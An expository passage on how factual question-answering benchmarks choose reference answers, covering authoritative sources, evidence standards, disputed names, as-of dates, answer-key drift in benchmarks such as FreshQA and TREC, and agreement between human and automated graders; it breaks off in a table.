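Losing bettors accused large token holders of fixing the result to win their own bets. The worry is understandable, because the ten largest voters hold tokens equal to about 30% of those used in an average vote, but The Defiant found no proof of manipulation. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied the accusation and told DL News that token holders have a strong incentive to vote honestly, because a rigged system would make their tokens worthless.

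Naming the source beforehand made newspapers the evidence and ruled out a bettor's or a tailor's own view of menswear. It did not settle which outlets were credible, how many made a consensus, or whether a reporter who writes "suit" in passing is judging the clothes or just using a short word for them. It also did not ensure that the people applying the rule would follow it. A menswear expert told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that "most people would not think of that as a suit".

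A benchmark designer could write three questions about Zelenskyy's outfit and the bet on it, each with its own reference answer. "Did most outlets call it a suit?" has the answer "yes", while "How did the Polymarket bet resolve?" has the answer "No". UMA's vote is a deciding source for the bet, but not for whether Zelenskyy wore a suit. To answer "Was it a suit?", the designer would need to define "suit", and that definition could determine whether the tie and the cut of the jacket matter.

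### How much evidence counts as enough

TruthfulQA (Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, 2021) was an early attempt to write down a standard of evidence for a benchmark. It contains 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, including one about knuckle cracking. Its designers were unusually explicit about what they meant by truth, though the benchmark is now mostly of historical interest.

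TruthfulQA counts a claim as true if it is literally true of the real world. Claims that hold only within a religion, ideology or other tradition do not count. A claim about what a star sign means for someone's personality is therefore false, even if every astrologer agrees with it. The paper likens its standard of evidence to that of scientific articles and Wikipedia.

That standard works well for astrology, but it doesn't set an exact threshold. A scientific journal may publish one small study as a finding that others need to repeat, while Wikipedia's editors may wait for a review of several studies. For the knuckle question, TruthfulQA's preferred answer is that nothing in particular happens. This is a stronger claim than "studies have found no link", and somebody had to judge that the existing studies justified it. The designers reduced the penalty for caution by counting "I have no comment"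 as truthful, and they measured informativeness separately.

The US government now includes a standard of truth in its contracts for language models. An executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies how to carry out the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending. The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

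Neither principle includes a list of reliable sources or a threshold for evidence. Each agency judges whether a model complies, using information the seller provides, such as documentation and, if the agency wants more, test results. An agency can end the contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

Agencies have since turned the principles into different contract terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) defines truth-seeking as being "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". Contractors must test their systems for bias. If the government "reasonably determines" that a contractor has materially failed to comply, it sends a notice and allows time for corrections before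 it can withhold payment.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, changed its terms several times. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes a June draft that would have required contractors to "ensure" compliance with the principles. The draft would also have allowed the government to run unannounced tests on benchmarks that contractors couldn't see in advance.

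The final version is softer and took effect on October 19, 2026, although formal rulemaking is still to come. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Will (2026) reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually and prioritise accuracy. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty remains, but most references to "unbiased AI principles" are gone. The government may still run automated tests for "truthfulness" and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, and may suspend a model at any time.

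Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much discretion this leaves. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Will (2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University, who welcomed the changes because the earlier requirement was unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new wording was less open to political abuse but said an official could still use it to pressure a seller.

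If a federal agency's chatbot answers "Gulf of Mexico", an official could call this inaccurate because the federal database uses "Gulf of America". The contractor could reply that reliable sources disagree, so the chatbot should have given both names. The rules support either reading, and the official who decides works for the government that changed the name.

This is partly how purchasing works. A buyer may specify what it wants, and a federal agency has a good reason to want federal place names in its documents. The rules also cover only models that the government buys. But a company that sells the same model to everyone may find it cheaper to give all its users the answer that satisfies its largest customer.

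### Four ways to grade a disputed question

A designer can sometimes remove the dispute by putting the authority into the question. "What does the US federal names database call the gulf?" has one answer that even Sheinbaum would accept. But this tests whether a model knows about a database, and few users ask questions that way. If the designer wants to keep the question as users would ask it, there are four main options:

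| Approach | What counts as correct for the gulf | What the designer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the question | Nothing, because there is no grade | Which disagreements are serious enough |
| Store one answer per jurisdiction | "Gulf of America" for US users, "Gulf of Mexico" for Mexican users | Which authorities count, and where |
| Accept any recognised answer | Either name | Whose recognition counts |
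| Grade the description of the dispute | Both names, with who uses each | What a fair description contains |

**Excluding disputed questions** is the easiest option, and FreshQA does this with controversial questions. It works only if the designer recognises a dispute in time. In 2024, a question about the name of the Gulf of Mexico would have passed any reasonable check. The designer therefore has to keep looking for new disputes, even among facts that seemed permanent.

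**A key with one answer per jurisdiction** follows Google's approach and gives users the name they are likely to see on local signs and documents. It suits matters that a government has the power to decide but is dangerous for those it only reports, because a state that denied a massacre could have its denial stored as the correct answer for its citizens.

This approach also conflicts with BorderLines. If the designer used language to guess where users live, an answer key that varies by jurisdiction would give full marks to a model that told Russian speakers that Crimea is Russian and Ukrainian speakers that it is Ukrainian. The same model would get the worst possible bias score from Li and colleagues, who consider it harmful to give people different facts depending on their language. Both positions are defensible, so a designer has to choose between them for the grade to be meaningful.

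**Accepting any recognised answer** works well for names, since "Gulf of Mexico" and "Gulf of America" refer to the same water and a user will understand either. It works badly for borders, because if a BorderLines question lists only the two claimants and both are acceptable, a model that guesses at random scores 100%. The designer must also decide what counts as recognised, and common tests give odd results. For example, a rule that accepts only UN members' claims would reject those of the Republic of China, which has governed Taiwan since 1945 but has no official UN recognition.

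**Grading the description** is closest to what a good encyclopedia does. For Crimea, a grader could check that the response says Russia has controlled the peninsula since 2014 and that most countries consider it part of Ukraine. Each statement is a sourced fact that the Russian and Ukrainian governments could both accept, even though they disagree about what follows. GPT-4's longer responses in 2023 would have earned at least some credit under this scheme.

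Anyone writing about a dispute has to decide what to include and how to word it. A response that gives both governments' claims equal space may hide that far more countries support one of them. "Annexed" and "rejoined" each favour a side, so a grader who penalises only one of those words favours a side too.

The Department of Energy's contract terms mention one partial check, "prompt-pair" tests. A tester makes two matching requests, such as one for the best case for Russia's claim and one for the best case for Ukraine's, and compares the responses. The tester can notice that the model helped with one and refused the other without knowing who is right. But equal treatment is a sensible goal only when both sides deserve it, and a model that argued equally well that the Moon landings happened and that they were faked would pass the test.

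## Fixing the date at which an answer must be true

On any given day, reliable sources agree on one answer to the question "Who is the President of the United States?" But the question doesn't include a date, and a reference answer may be several years old. A designer therefore has to choose the date at which an answer must be true, and the same response can be correct for one date and incorrect for another.

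SimpleQA mostly avoids the need to fix a date by excluding questions whose answers change. A designer who wants to test whether a model's knowledge is current can't exclude those questions.

### Four as-of rules

| As-of date | Correct answer to "Who is the President of the United States?" |
|---|---|
| Date of the supporting document | Ronald Reagan, if the document is from 1987 |
| Date of the newest document in the collection | Bill Clinton, if the newest document is from 2000 |
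| Date stated in the question | Joe Biden, if the question adds "at the end of 2023" |
| Day of grading | Donald Trump, if the day is in December 2026 |

The first two rules come from TREC, a series of contests organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. From 1999, TREC included a contest in which computer systems searched a fixed collection of documents and returned a short answer with one document that supported it. Dang, Lin and Kelly, in *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track*, explain that an answer originally had to be true at the date of the document cited. If a question asked for the US president, "Ronald Reagan" was correct if the system cited a document from 1987, even if more recent documents in the collection supported "George Bush".

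This rule is easy to apply because the assessor only has to read one document. But it gives a system no reason to look for newer information. A person who asks who the president is wants the current one, yet a system could get full credit for a name that was years out of date.

The organisers began to change the rule after they introduced groups of questions about a single event, which implied a date of their own. In a group about France winning the football World Cup, the only correct answer to "Who was the coach of the French team?" was Aimé Jacquet, who coached the team in 1998. For other questions in the present tense, the 2006 contest required an answer that was true at the date of the last document in the collection. Assessors could give five grades, two of which differed only in how they treated time:

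- **Locally correct:** the cited document supports the answer, but a more recent document contradicts it.
- **Globally correct:** the cited document supports the answer, and no later document contradicts it.

Only globally correct answers counted towards the main score for short factual questions. "Ronald Reagan", supported by a document from 1987, would have been locally correct. The "locally correct" grade is still useful because it distinguishes systems that return outdated answers from those that return answers that were never correct.

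Under the newest-document rule, an answer only has to be current as of the latest documents in the collection. In 2006 the systems searched news articles that ended in 2000, so the globally correct answer to a question about the current U.S. president would have been Bill Clinton, although George W. Bush had been in office for more than five years. The rule was fair because every system searched the same articles, but that answer wouldn't satisfy a user.

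A date in the question removes most of the ambiguity and lets the reference answer stay the same, but the date has to be precise enough. "Who was president in 2025?" has two answers, because Biden was in office until January 20 and Trump took over that day.

The day-of-grading rule comes closest to what users want, but it is fairer to judge an answer by the day the model gave it, because grading may happen later. If a model named Joe Biden as the US president on January 19, 2025, and somebody graded the response two days later, the day-of-grading rule, applied strictly, would count the answer as wrong even though it was correct when given.

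### The right name for the wrong reason

A model's outdated answer can also happen to be correct. A model whose training data ends in 2020 would name Donald Trump as president, and in December 2026 a grader would mark this correct. Vu and colleagues noticed a similar case when they built FreshQA. The television series *Succession* was the most recent winner of the Emmy for best drama when they wrote their paper, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could give the right answer without any data on the later award.

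In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wang and colleagues use temporal databases to test models on facts that change over time. A temporal database stores each fact with the period during which it was true, such as a president's name with the start and end of the term. A program can use these records to write questions about different dates and look up the answers. The researchers grade the dates a model gives in its explanation as well as the answer itself. If the question asked who was US president in 2026, "Donald Trump, who took office in January 2017" would have the right name but the wrong start date.

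Grading the dates as well can only lower a model's score. It takes away points for lucky answers, but also when a model has learned the current fact and gives the wrong start date. That error matters less to a user who asked only for a name. The database also needs a rule for when a fact begins. For example, a president wins an election in November but takes office in January, and a source might record either date.

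### FreshQA's four categories

FreshQA's 600 questions originally fell into four equal groups, each with 125 questions for testing and 25 for development:

| Category | How often the answer changes | Example | Answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | Almost never | What breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping? | Pembroke Welsh Corgi |
| Slow-changing | Over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? | Five |
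| Fast-changing | Within a year or less | Which game won the Spiel des Jahres most recently? | Dorfromantik |
| False-premise | Depends on the premise | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? | He was not allowed to play |

The categories are predictions, and even the never-changing category needs some care. One of its examples asks whether Virginia Woolf's novel about the Ramsay family has entered the public domain in the United States. The reference answer is "yes", but the novel, *To the Lighthouse*, only entered the public domain in 2023, the year Vu and colleagues published FreshQA, so the answer would have been "no" a year earlier. The question counts as never-changing only because a work normally enters the public domain once.

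A question can also move between categories. Vu and colleagues give the example "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" In 2023 this was a false-premise question, because Musk had no spouse. If he married again, it would become a fast-changing question, and "he isn't married" would become incorrect on the day of the wedding. Vu and colleagues warn that the four categories may not stay equal in size. One model's false-premise score from one year and another model's from a later year may therefore be based on different questions.

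To make updates manageable, the designers stored a date for the next review of each question. They can check the Spiel des Jahres question after the jury announces its prize without rechecking the question about the Queen's dogs. This works well for scheduled events, but not for a sudden resignation or death. The question writers also recorded the year in which each answer last changed.

### How recently FreshQA was updated

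On FreshQA's project page, Vu and colleagues promise updates "weekly or upon request" and ask users to report changes they have missed. They also keep the older versions online. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, copied the page on May 9, 2025. That copy lists 54 versions over about 62 weeks, from February 26, 2024 to May 6, 2025, with another due a week later. This is a good record for volunteer work on hundreds of questions.

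The longest gap between versions of the key ran from December 18, 2024 to February 3, 2025, and Trump took office during it. Anyone who used the December key at the end of January to grade a question about the current president would have marked the right answer wrong, even though that key was the latest version.

The FreshQA scores that Vu and colleagues published in 2023 are out of date. They tested models without a search engine on April 26, 2023, and the best got 46.4% under the more lenient of FreshQA's two grading modes. GPT-4 never got more than 15% of the fast-changing questions right, and declined to answer 60% of them. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 with web search got 85.7% on 49 FreshQA questions that were fast-changing and needed several steps of reasoning. None of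 those questions had a reference year later than 2025, so the researchers may have used a 2025 version of FreshQA.

### SealQA's effective years

SealQA (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests models that can search the web. Experts wrote the questions and revised them until leading models consistently failed. A question can have an effective year, so a grader can interpret words such as "latest" without rewriting the question.

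Hu and colleagues took 64 fast-changing questions from SealQA and told each model to answer as of the question's year, or as of the end of that year if the answer depended on the exact day. They gave the same instruction for FreshQA. This is a practical way to use an older answer key with a live search engine, because the model has been told which year to answer for and shouldn't simply report the newest fact it finds.

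The autograder needs a similar instruction, since it may also have learned facts newer than those in the key. For FreshQA, Hu and colleagues told the autograder to grade against the stored references and added, "Do not replace them with newer facts." Without this instruction, an autograder could use facts from 2025 to reject a response that was right for 2024.

A year is still a fairly imprecise as-of date. Of the 64 SealQA questions, 33 are dated 2025 and 21 are dated 2026. The study appeared in October 2026, so the stated year had not yet ended for a third of the questions. A reference answer written in March 2026 could also be correct then but wrong by December, with the same stated year.

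The instruction also defines "last year" as the effective year itself. Someone who asks in 2025 who won a tournament last year ordinarily means 2024, but under this rule the correct answer is the 2025 winner. The models received the rule in the prompt, but a user who reads only the questions and reference answers could easily misjudge a response.

Some questions contain a date that doesn't fix the answer. SealQA's grading instructions include the question of how many players have scored 60 or more points in a regular-season NBA game "since 2024", with 8 as the reference answer. The question has no end date, so the number can rise every season.

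### Measuring how far a key has drifted

For their check of five older benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues defined two main measures in *When Benchmarks Age*. For each of *N* time-sensitive questions, let *y* be the stored reference answer, *y\** the current answer and *ŷ* the model's response. Then:

Dataset Drift Score = (number of questions where *y* ≠ *y\**) / *N*

Evaluation Misleading Rate = (number of questions where *ŷ* = *y\** and *ŷ* ≠ *y*) / *N*

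The first measures how much of the answer key has changed. The second measures how often a model gives the current answer and loses a point for it. Two answers count as equal if they state the same fact, even in different words.

Suppose that a key from 2021 contains five questions, and somebody tests an invented model with it at the end of 2025:

| Question | Key from 2021 | Answer at the end of 2025 | Response | Outdated key? | Misleading grade? |
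|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president | Joe Biden | Donald Trump | Donald Trump | Yes | Yes |
| Pope | Francis | Leo XIV | Francis | Yes | No |
| Most populous country | China | India | India | Yes | Yes |
| UN secretary-general | António Guterres | António Guterres | António Guterres | No | No |
| French president | Emmanuel Macron | Emmanuel Macron | François Hollande | No | No |

Three of the five reference answers are out of date, so the Dataset Drift Score is 60%. The model gave the current answer to two of those three questions and was marked wrong on both, so the Evaluation Misleading Rate is 40%.

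The second measure doesn't count the points that an outdated key awards to wrong answers. "Francis" was wrong by the end of 2025, but it matches the old key. The model therefore scores 40% with the old key and 60% with current answers, a difference of only 20 points. Jiang and colleagues call this difference the Temporal Alignment Gap, and it is a better guide to how much the overall score would change.

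An outdated answer key can also change which model ranks first. Llama 3.1 8B matched the old key on 70.0% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, and Ministral 8B on 54.7%. When Jiang and colleagues used current answers instead, Llama, which had received credit for outdated answers, fell to 57.6%, and Ministral rose to 59.6%.

### The drift in five benchmarks

Jiang and colleagues collected current answers on July 18 and 19, 2025 and reported these results:

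| Benchmark | Release year | Time-sensitive questions | Drift among them | Outdated share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 251 of 11,313 | 37.05% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 450 of 3,270 | 63.78% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 798 of 7,830 | 24.19% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 (first version 2021) | 160 of 817 | 36.88% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 276 of 2,475 | 28.26% | 3.2% |

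The drift percentages cover only the time-sensitive questions, so the share of all questions affected is smaller. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Jiang and colleagues calculated that share for each benchmark (last column) and complained that the paper should have included it. For three of the five benchmarks, it is about 3% or less. Jiang and colleagues replied that this understates the problem, because models regularly lose points for correct answers to time-sensitive questions. The reviewer's figure is the relevant one for someone who reads only a benchmark's total score, while the drift percentages matter more for someone who wants to know whether a model is up to date.

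Two of the drift figures also conflict with the paper's other results. On BoolQ, GPT-4o mini matched the current answer on 77.78% of the time-sensitive questions. It matched only the current answer on 17.11%, so it matched both the current answer and the old key on 60.67%. If one response states the same fact as both answers, the two answers must agree, so at least 60.67% of the key was unchanged. The drift was therefore at most about 39%, far below the reported 63.78%.

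The 24.19% drift reported for Natural Questions looks too low. GPT-4o mini matched only the current answer on 24.06% of the questions and only the old answer on another 11.02%. The two answers must differ in both cases, so the drift is at least 35%. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to compare the answers, and human checkers found it was right 97% of the time, so its mistakes probably don't explain a gap this large.

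The most likely explanation is a mix-up in the paper's results. The figures 63.78% and 24.19% exactly match the shares of current answers that another model, Qwen2.5 14B, gave on BoolQ and Natural Questions, so someone may have copied them into the wrong row. It is safer not to rely on either number until Jiang and colleagues publish a correction.

The other three figures are more plausible, but they don't rise steadily with the benchmark's age. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA have almost the same drift, although TriviaQA is about five years older. A benchmark's release date can also be later than the date of its answers. SelfAware came out in 2023 but took questions from several older datasets, including TriviaQA. The type of question probably matters too, since an answer key full of current office-holders will go out of date faster than one full of sports records.

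### Where the current answers came from

Jiang and colleagues couldn't identify an outdated answer without a newer one to compare it with. They built a program to find these answers:

1. It searched for a Wikipedia page about the question, and GPT-4o mini extracted the answer.
2. If Wikipedia didn't cover the question well enough, the program split it into smaller questions and searched Google for each.
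3. A language model decided whether the results were sufficient. If not, it wrote a new query, up to a limit of 15 searches.
4. A language model then wrote the final answer from the evidence.

The program tried Wikipedia first but found answers there for only 22.3% of the questions. For the rest, it relied on whatever pages Google returned. In step 3, the language model had instructions to accept a reasonable answer even if the information was "not the most recent", and to reject information for its age only if it was more than a decade out of date and not marked as outdated. The program could therefore have compared an old reference answer with another old answer and counted the difference as drift.

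Three experts reviewed 105 of the program's answers and judged 94 of them (89.52%) accurate. The paper's main text says that the reviewers compared each answer with the evidence the program had found, but the appendix says that they judged whether it was factually correct. If they only compared answers with the evidence, the check could not catch an answer copied accurately from an inaccurate page.

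Even an error rate of about 10% can inflate the measured drift. A wrong "current" answer will usually differ from the reference answer, so the program will count the reference answer as outdated even when it is still correct. If this happened to about a tenth of TriviaQA's unchanged answers, its true drift would be around 30% instead of 37%.

However, the drift rate among questions that really are time-sensitive could be higher than the reported figure. A language model chose the time-sensitive questions, and a check on 150 questions suggests that about one in six of those it chose had answers that don't change, which lowers the average drift.

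Some differences between the old and new answers may have nothing to do with time. In their reply to the reviewer, Jiang and colleagues cite a BoolQ question about whether people have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. They call the reference answer, "yes", outdated because viewers can now either watch free with adverts or pay to remove them. But the passage that supports the old answer describes a separate subscription, ITV Hub+, which removed adverts. This suggests that the ordinary service was already free, so the reference answer was probably wrong, or at least misleading, from the start.

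BoolQ also shows why it's hard to call an answer outdated without choosing an as-of rule. Its designers built it as a reading test, in which a model answers a yes/no question about a passage it is given. Under TREC's original rule, the date of the passage would be the as-of date, and an answer that the passage supports would stay correct forever. Without the passages, GPT-4o mini agreed more with current answers than with the old key, by 4.4 points. When Jiang and colleagues included the passages, it agreed more with the old key, by 14.9 points. They conclude that old passages mislead models, which is a fair description if the test is meant to measure what a model knows about the world today, but not if it is a reading test, where the model is supposed to answer from the passage.

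### What recent failures reveal about the key

Hu and colleagues examined more recent questions and had people check the reference answers. Their system, TREK, is designed to identify whether a model failed because it didn't retrieve the right page or because it misused the page it had. They combined the 49 FreshQA questions and 64 SealQA questions with 31 from InfoDeepSeek, another test of web search. They kept the original reference answers, including any errors, and reviewed the questions that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got wrong.

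Many of the errors turned out to be in the answer key. According to Hu and colleagues, 86% of these annotation errors came from evolving knowledge. In 76% the answer had changed, and in 10% the linked page no longer supported the answer. A page can stop supporting an answer that is still correct, because website owners rewrite or remove pages. An archived copy of the page would solve that problem, but not the problem of answers that change.

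The paper's text doesn't give the counts behind these shares, but other results narrow them down. GPT-5.4 failed on 43 of the 144 questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 51. The paper's significance tests are consistent with 18 genuine failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, which leaves 25 for each model apparently caused by errors in the key or the autograder. Shares of 76% and 10% would match 16 and 2 out of 21 questions, or 38 and 5 out of all 50 such failures. This reconstruction is uncertain, partly because an appendix describes all 94 failures as errors by the models' systems. Either way, the percentages come from a few dozen errors at most.

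If the reconstruction is right, dropping the 25 questions for each model would raise GPT-5.4's score from 70% to about 85% and Gemini's from 65% to about 78%. GPT-5.4 would still score higher.

The review could also have missed outdated answers, because when a model repeated an old answer that was still in the key, the autograder marked it correct and nobody checked it. But Hu and colleagues chose questions whose answers change quickly, so the 86% doesn't apply to benchmarks like SimpleQA.

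### Frozen and refreshed keys

A designer with time-sensitive questions can freeze the answer key or keep updating it. A frozen key makes models easy to compare, because every model is graded on the same questions and reference answers. But the key becomes less accurate every year, and it penalises the most up-to-date models.

A refreshed key better measures whether a model's answers are correct now, but scores from different dates measure different things. Suppose a model without a search engine gets 70 out of 100 questions right. A year later, 20 of the answers have changed, including 14 that it used to get right, so it now scores 56. If a new model scores 60 on the updated key, it looks worse than the old model, whose published score is 70, even though the old model scores only 56 on the updated key.

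Vu and colleagues ask researchers to use the latest version of FreshQA and to test models as close as possible to its release date. Older versions remain available, so researchers can also test two models on the same version. This works for models that answer from memory, but a model with a search engine will find pages from after the version's date, and researchers can't easily restore the web to its state that week.

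Updating an answer key by program is cheap, but keeping it accurate is harder. Jiang and colleagues spent $49.53 to find new answers to 798 questions from Natural Questions, or about six cents each. In a test by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini got 70.8% of the questions right when it saw only the pages that contained the answer. Adding outdated pages lowered this to 64.6%. Adding a mix of outdated pages and often newer pages that answered a slightly different question lowered it to 55.6%. A model that updates a key by taking the newest plausible answer could likewise choose one that answers a slightly different question, and would then store it as the reference answer.

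*AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark about Australian clinical policy, keeps a public list of changes so that readers can tell which scores are comparable. In October 2026 its designers corrected the key for a question on acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline. They had stored the models' earlier responses, so they could regrade them without running any of the 28 models again. They state that a score is comparable only with scores from the same version or from later versions that just added models.

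If the responses are stored, graders can regrade them when the answer key changes, and so distinguish a change in the key from a change in the model. They can't do this with only a published score. But it has to be clear which date the new grade refers to. If a guideline changes in October, a model that gave the old advice in July was right when it answered. Regrading that response with the October guideline shows whether the advice is still safe to use, not whether the model made a mistake in July.

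*LiveSearch* (2026) instead gives each question about financial data a short program that retrieves the answer, and reruns all the programs every day. For American shares, it uses the last completed trading session, so that a price that is still changing doesn't become a reference answer. It saves each day's answers with the date and grades a model's responses against the answers from the day the model was tested, so a response that was correct in March is still marked correct if it is regraded in June.

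Even so, two models tested on different days are graded against different answers. They may also get different questions, since *LiveSearch* leaves out any question that has no data that day, so the fairest comparison is to test both models on the same day. The method also needs a database that a program can query, which exists for share prices but not for most facts about people, such as whether Elon Musk has married again.

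Even when models are tested on the same day, one with a later knowledge cutoff can have an advantage. In the study by Hu and colleagues, 91 of the 144 questions were about 2025. OpenAI gives August 2025 as the cutoff for GPT-5.4, while Google gives January 2025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without web search, GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of the questions correctly and Gemini 34.0%. With search, the gap shrank from 14.6 points to 5.5, so part of GPT-5.4's lead probably came from training data that covered more of 2025. Cutoffs can't explain every difference in scores, because Claude Opus 4.6 has a later cutoff than Gemini, May 2025, but got only 26.4% without search. Still, GPT-5.4's lead would probably have been smaller if the same questions had been about 2024.

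## Comparing the answer with the key

Even when the source and the date are settled, a grader has to decide whether a response means the same as the reference answer. For example, if the reference answer is "July 14, 1789", the grader must judge whether "July 14" is enough.

A program can avoid this judgement by accepting only responses that match the reference answer exactly, but it then rejects many correct ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) tested exact matching on 141 answers. The method rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%), partly because they were worded differently, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Accepting a response when either text contained the other cut the false rejections to 19, but two wrong answers were then accepted. Most benchmarks therefore use human graders or autograders, which can recognise a paraphrase but can also disagree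 about it.

### Three assessors at TREC-8

Ellen Voorhees and Dawn Tice measured disagreement among assessors in *The TREC-8 Question Answering Track Evaluation*, a study of the first TREC question-answering contest, held in 1999. For each question, three assessors read the systems' short answers, called answer strings, and decided for themselves whether each string answered it.

The assessors disagreed on 6% of the strings. For the date of the storming of the Bastille, they differed over whether "July 14" or "1789" alone was enough. Assessors can agree on when it happened and still disagree about how much of the date the person asking wants. For the location of the Taj Mahal, they differed over whether to accept Atlantic City, which had a casino of that name.

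The 6% makes the assessors look more consistent than they were, because most of the strings were plainly wrong and easy to reject. Voorhees and Tice therefore also calculated the overlap, which ignores the strings that everyone rejected:

overlap = strings that all three accept / strings that at least one accepts.

Suppose three assessors judge 100 strings. They all reject 83, all accept 11 and split on 6, so they disagree on only 6% of the strings. But of the 17 strings that at least one assessor accepts, all three accept only 11, an overlap of about 0.65. The actual overlap was 0.641.

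These differences hardly affected the ranking of the systems. Voorhees and Tice built many alternative sets of judgements by picking one of the three assessors at random for each question, and ranked the systems again with each set. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Tau averaged about 0.96 and never fell below 0.91. A tau of 0.96 means that two rankings order about 2% of the pairs of systems differently.

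The rankings were stable because a strict assessor is strict with every system. All the systems' scores fall together, and the random mixing spreads the strictness over the questions. Stable rankings help show which system is best, but they are less useful for finding what share of its answers are right. This explanation also doesn't apply to a rule that penalises the way one system answers. If one system always gives only the year, a grader who insists on full dates will lower only that system's score.

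A written rule can remove much of the disagreement. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), three people graded responses to trivia questions with instructions to mark "December" as incorrect if the reference answer was "December 20". Each agreed with the majority more than 98% of the time. That figure can't be compared directly with the overlap of 0.641, but the rule would have settled the argument about the Bastille. Somebody still had to choose the rule, and the opposite one would probably have produced similar agreement.

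### One response under four rules

SimpleQA and FreshQA have different rules for uncertainty and extra detail. In SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues allow a response to express doubt, as long as it doesn't name a rival answer. Their prompt accepts a response that names Barack Obama's daughters and adds that it would "have to double check". But a response that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect "even if the contradiction is hedged". In their question about a goalscorer, a response that adds a second, wrong name is incorrect even if the model says it isn't sure.

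Haas and colleagues relaxed this rule for SimpleQA Verified. A response may mention several candidates if it settles on one as the most likely, and the autograder then grades that one.

Vu and colleagues grade FreshQA responses in two modes. In relaxed mode, they grade the main answer and allow a false detail that doesn't significantly affect it. In strict mode, they give no credit if any claim in the response, however minor, is false. Both modes require a "confident and definitive answer", unless the correct answer is obvious from the response.

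Suppose that the question is when *The Settlers of Catan* won the Spiel des Jahres, with 1995 as the reference answer. A model responds: "Probably 1995, though it might have been 1996. It was Klaus Teuber's first win." The last sentence is false, because Teuber, the game's designer, had already won three times. The grades would work out roughly as follows, with a second column for the same response without the hedge:

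| Rule | "Probably 1995, though it might have been 1996. It was Klaus Teuber's first win." | "1995. It was Klaus Teuber's first win." |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Incorrect | Correct |
| SimpleQA Verified | Correct | Correct |
| FreshQA, Relaxed | No credit | Correct |
| FreshQA, Strict | No credit | No credit |

SimpleQA's rule deters guessing, while SimpleQA Verified's rule lets a model express uncertainty. Strict grading makes sense if readers will rely on the whole response, but it also discourages models from offering useful detail.

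The choice between Relaxed and Strict grading can change a ranking, unlike the disagreements at TREC-8. On FreshQA's false-premise questions, GPT-4 scored highest under Relaxed (66.9%), and ChatGPT scored highest under Strict (42.7%). Both models lost points under Strict partly because they often gave outdated answers, many of which began with a warning about the model's knowledge cutoff. These models are from 2023, but any current model with a distinctive way of answering could gain or lose in the same way.

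The benchmarks also differ on smaller points. SimpleQA accepts "Michelle" as the name of Barack Obama's wife because the surname is obvious, while FreshQA rejects "Jeff" as the founder of Amazon. FreshQA also rejects "Zero" as the number of times Jeremy Corbyn has served as British prime minister. The number is right, but Vu and colleagues treat the question as having a false premise and require the response to point out that he never held the office.

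*AA-Omniscience* has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for responses that are accurate but not detailed enough. If a question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place and the reference answer is 24.8, then "25" is partially correct. The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, neither rewards nor penalises such a response:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

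*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses the same grades but counts partially correct responses as correct and leaves out questions that the model declined. Suppose that a model gets 40 questions correct, 10 partially correct and 30 incorrect, and declines 20. Its accuracy is 40% by the original method and 62.5% by this one.

### How often graders agree

Wei and colleagues did not formally study SimpleQA's autograder, but they read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades. The autograder did worse in their audit of the answer key, where it rejected 56 of a third trainer's answers, 15 of them wrongly. These results are compatible because the trainer was usually right, so there were few wrong answers to reject, and a small number of mistakes made up a large share of the rejections.

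Other researchers have compared people with autograders, or autograders with each other. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) had two people check an autograder's grades on a test of memory for long conversations. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* graded the same responses with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used three small models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

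| Study | Responses | Two people | Person and autograder | Two autograders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, Relaxed | 100 | 99% | 96.5% | |
| FreshQA, Strict | 100 | 96% | 96% | |
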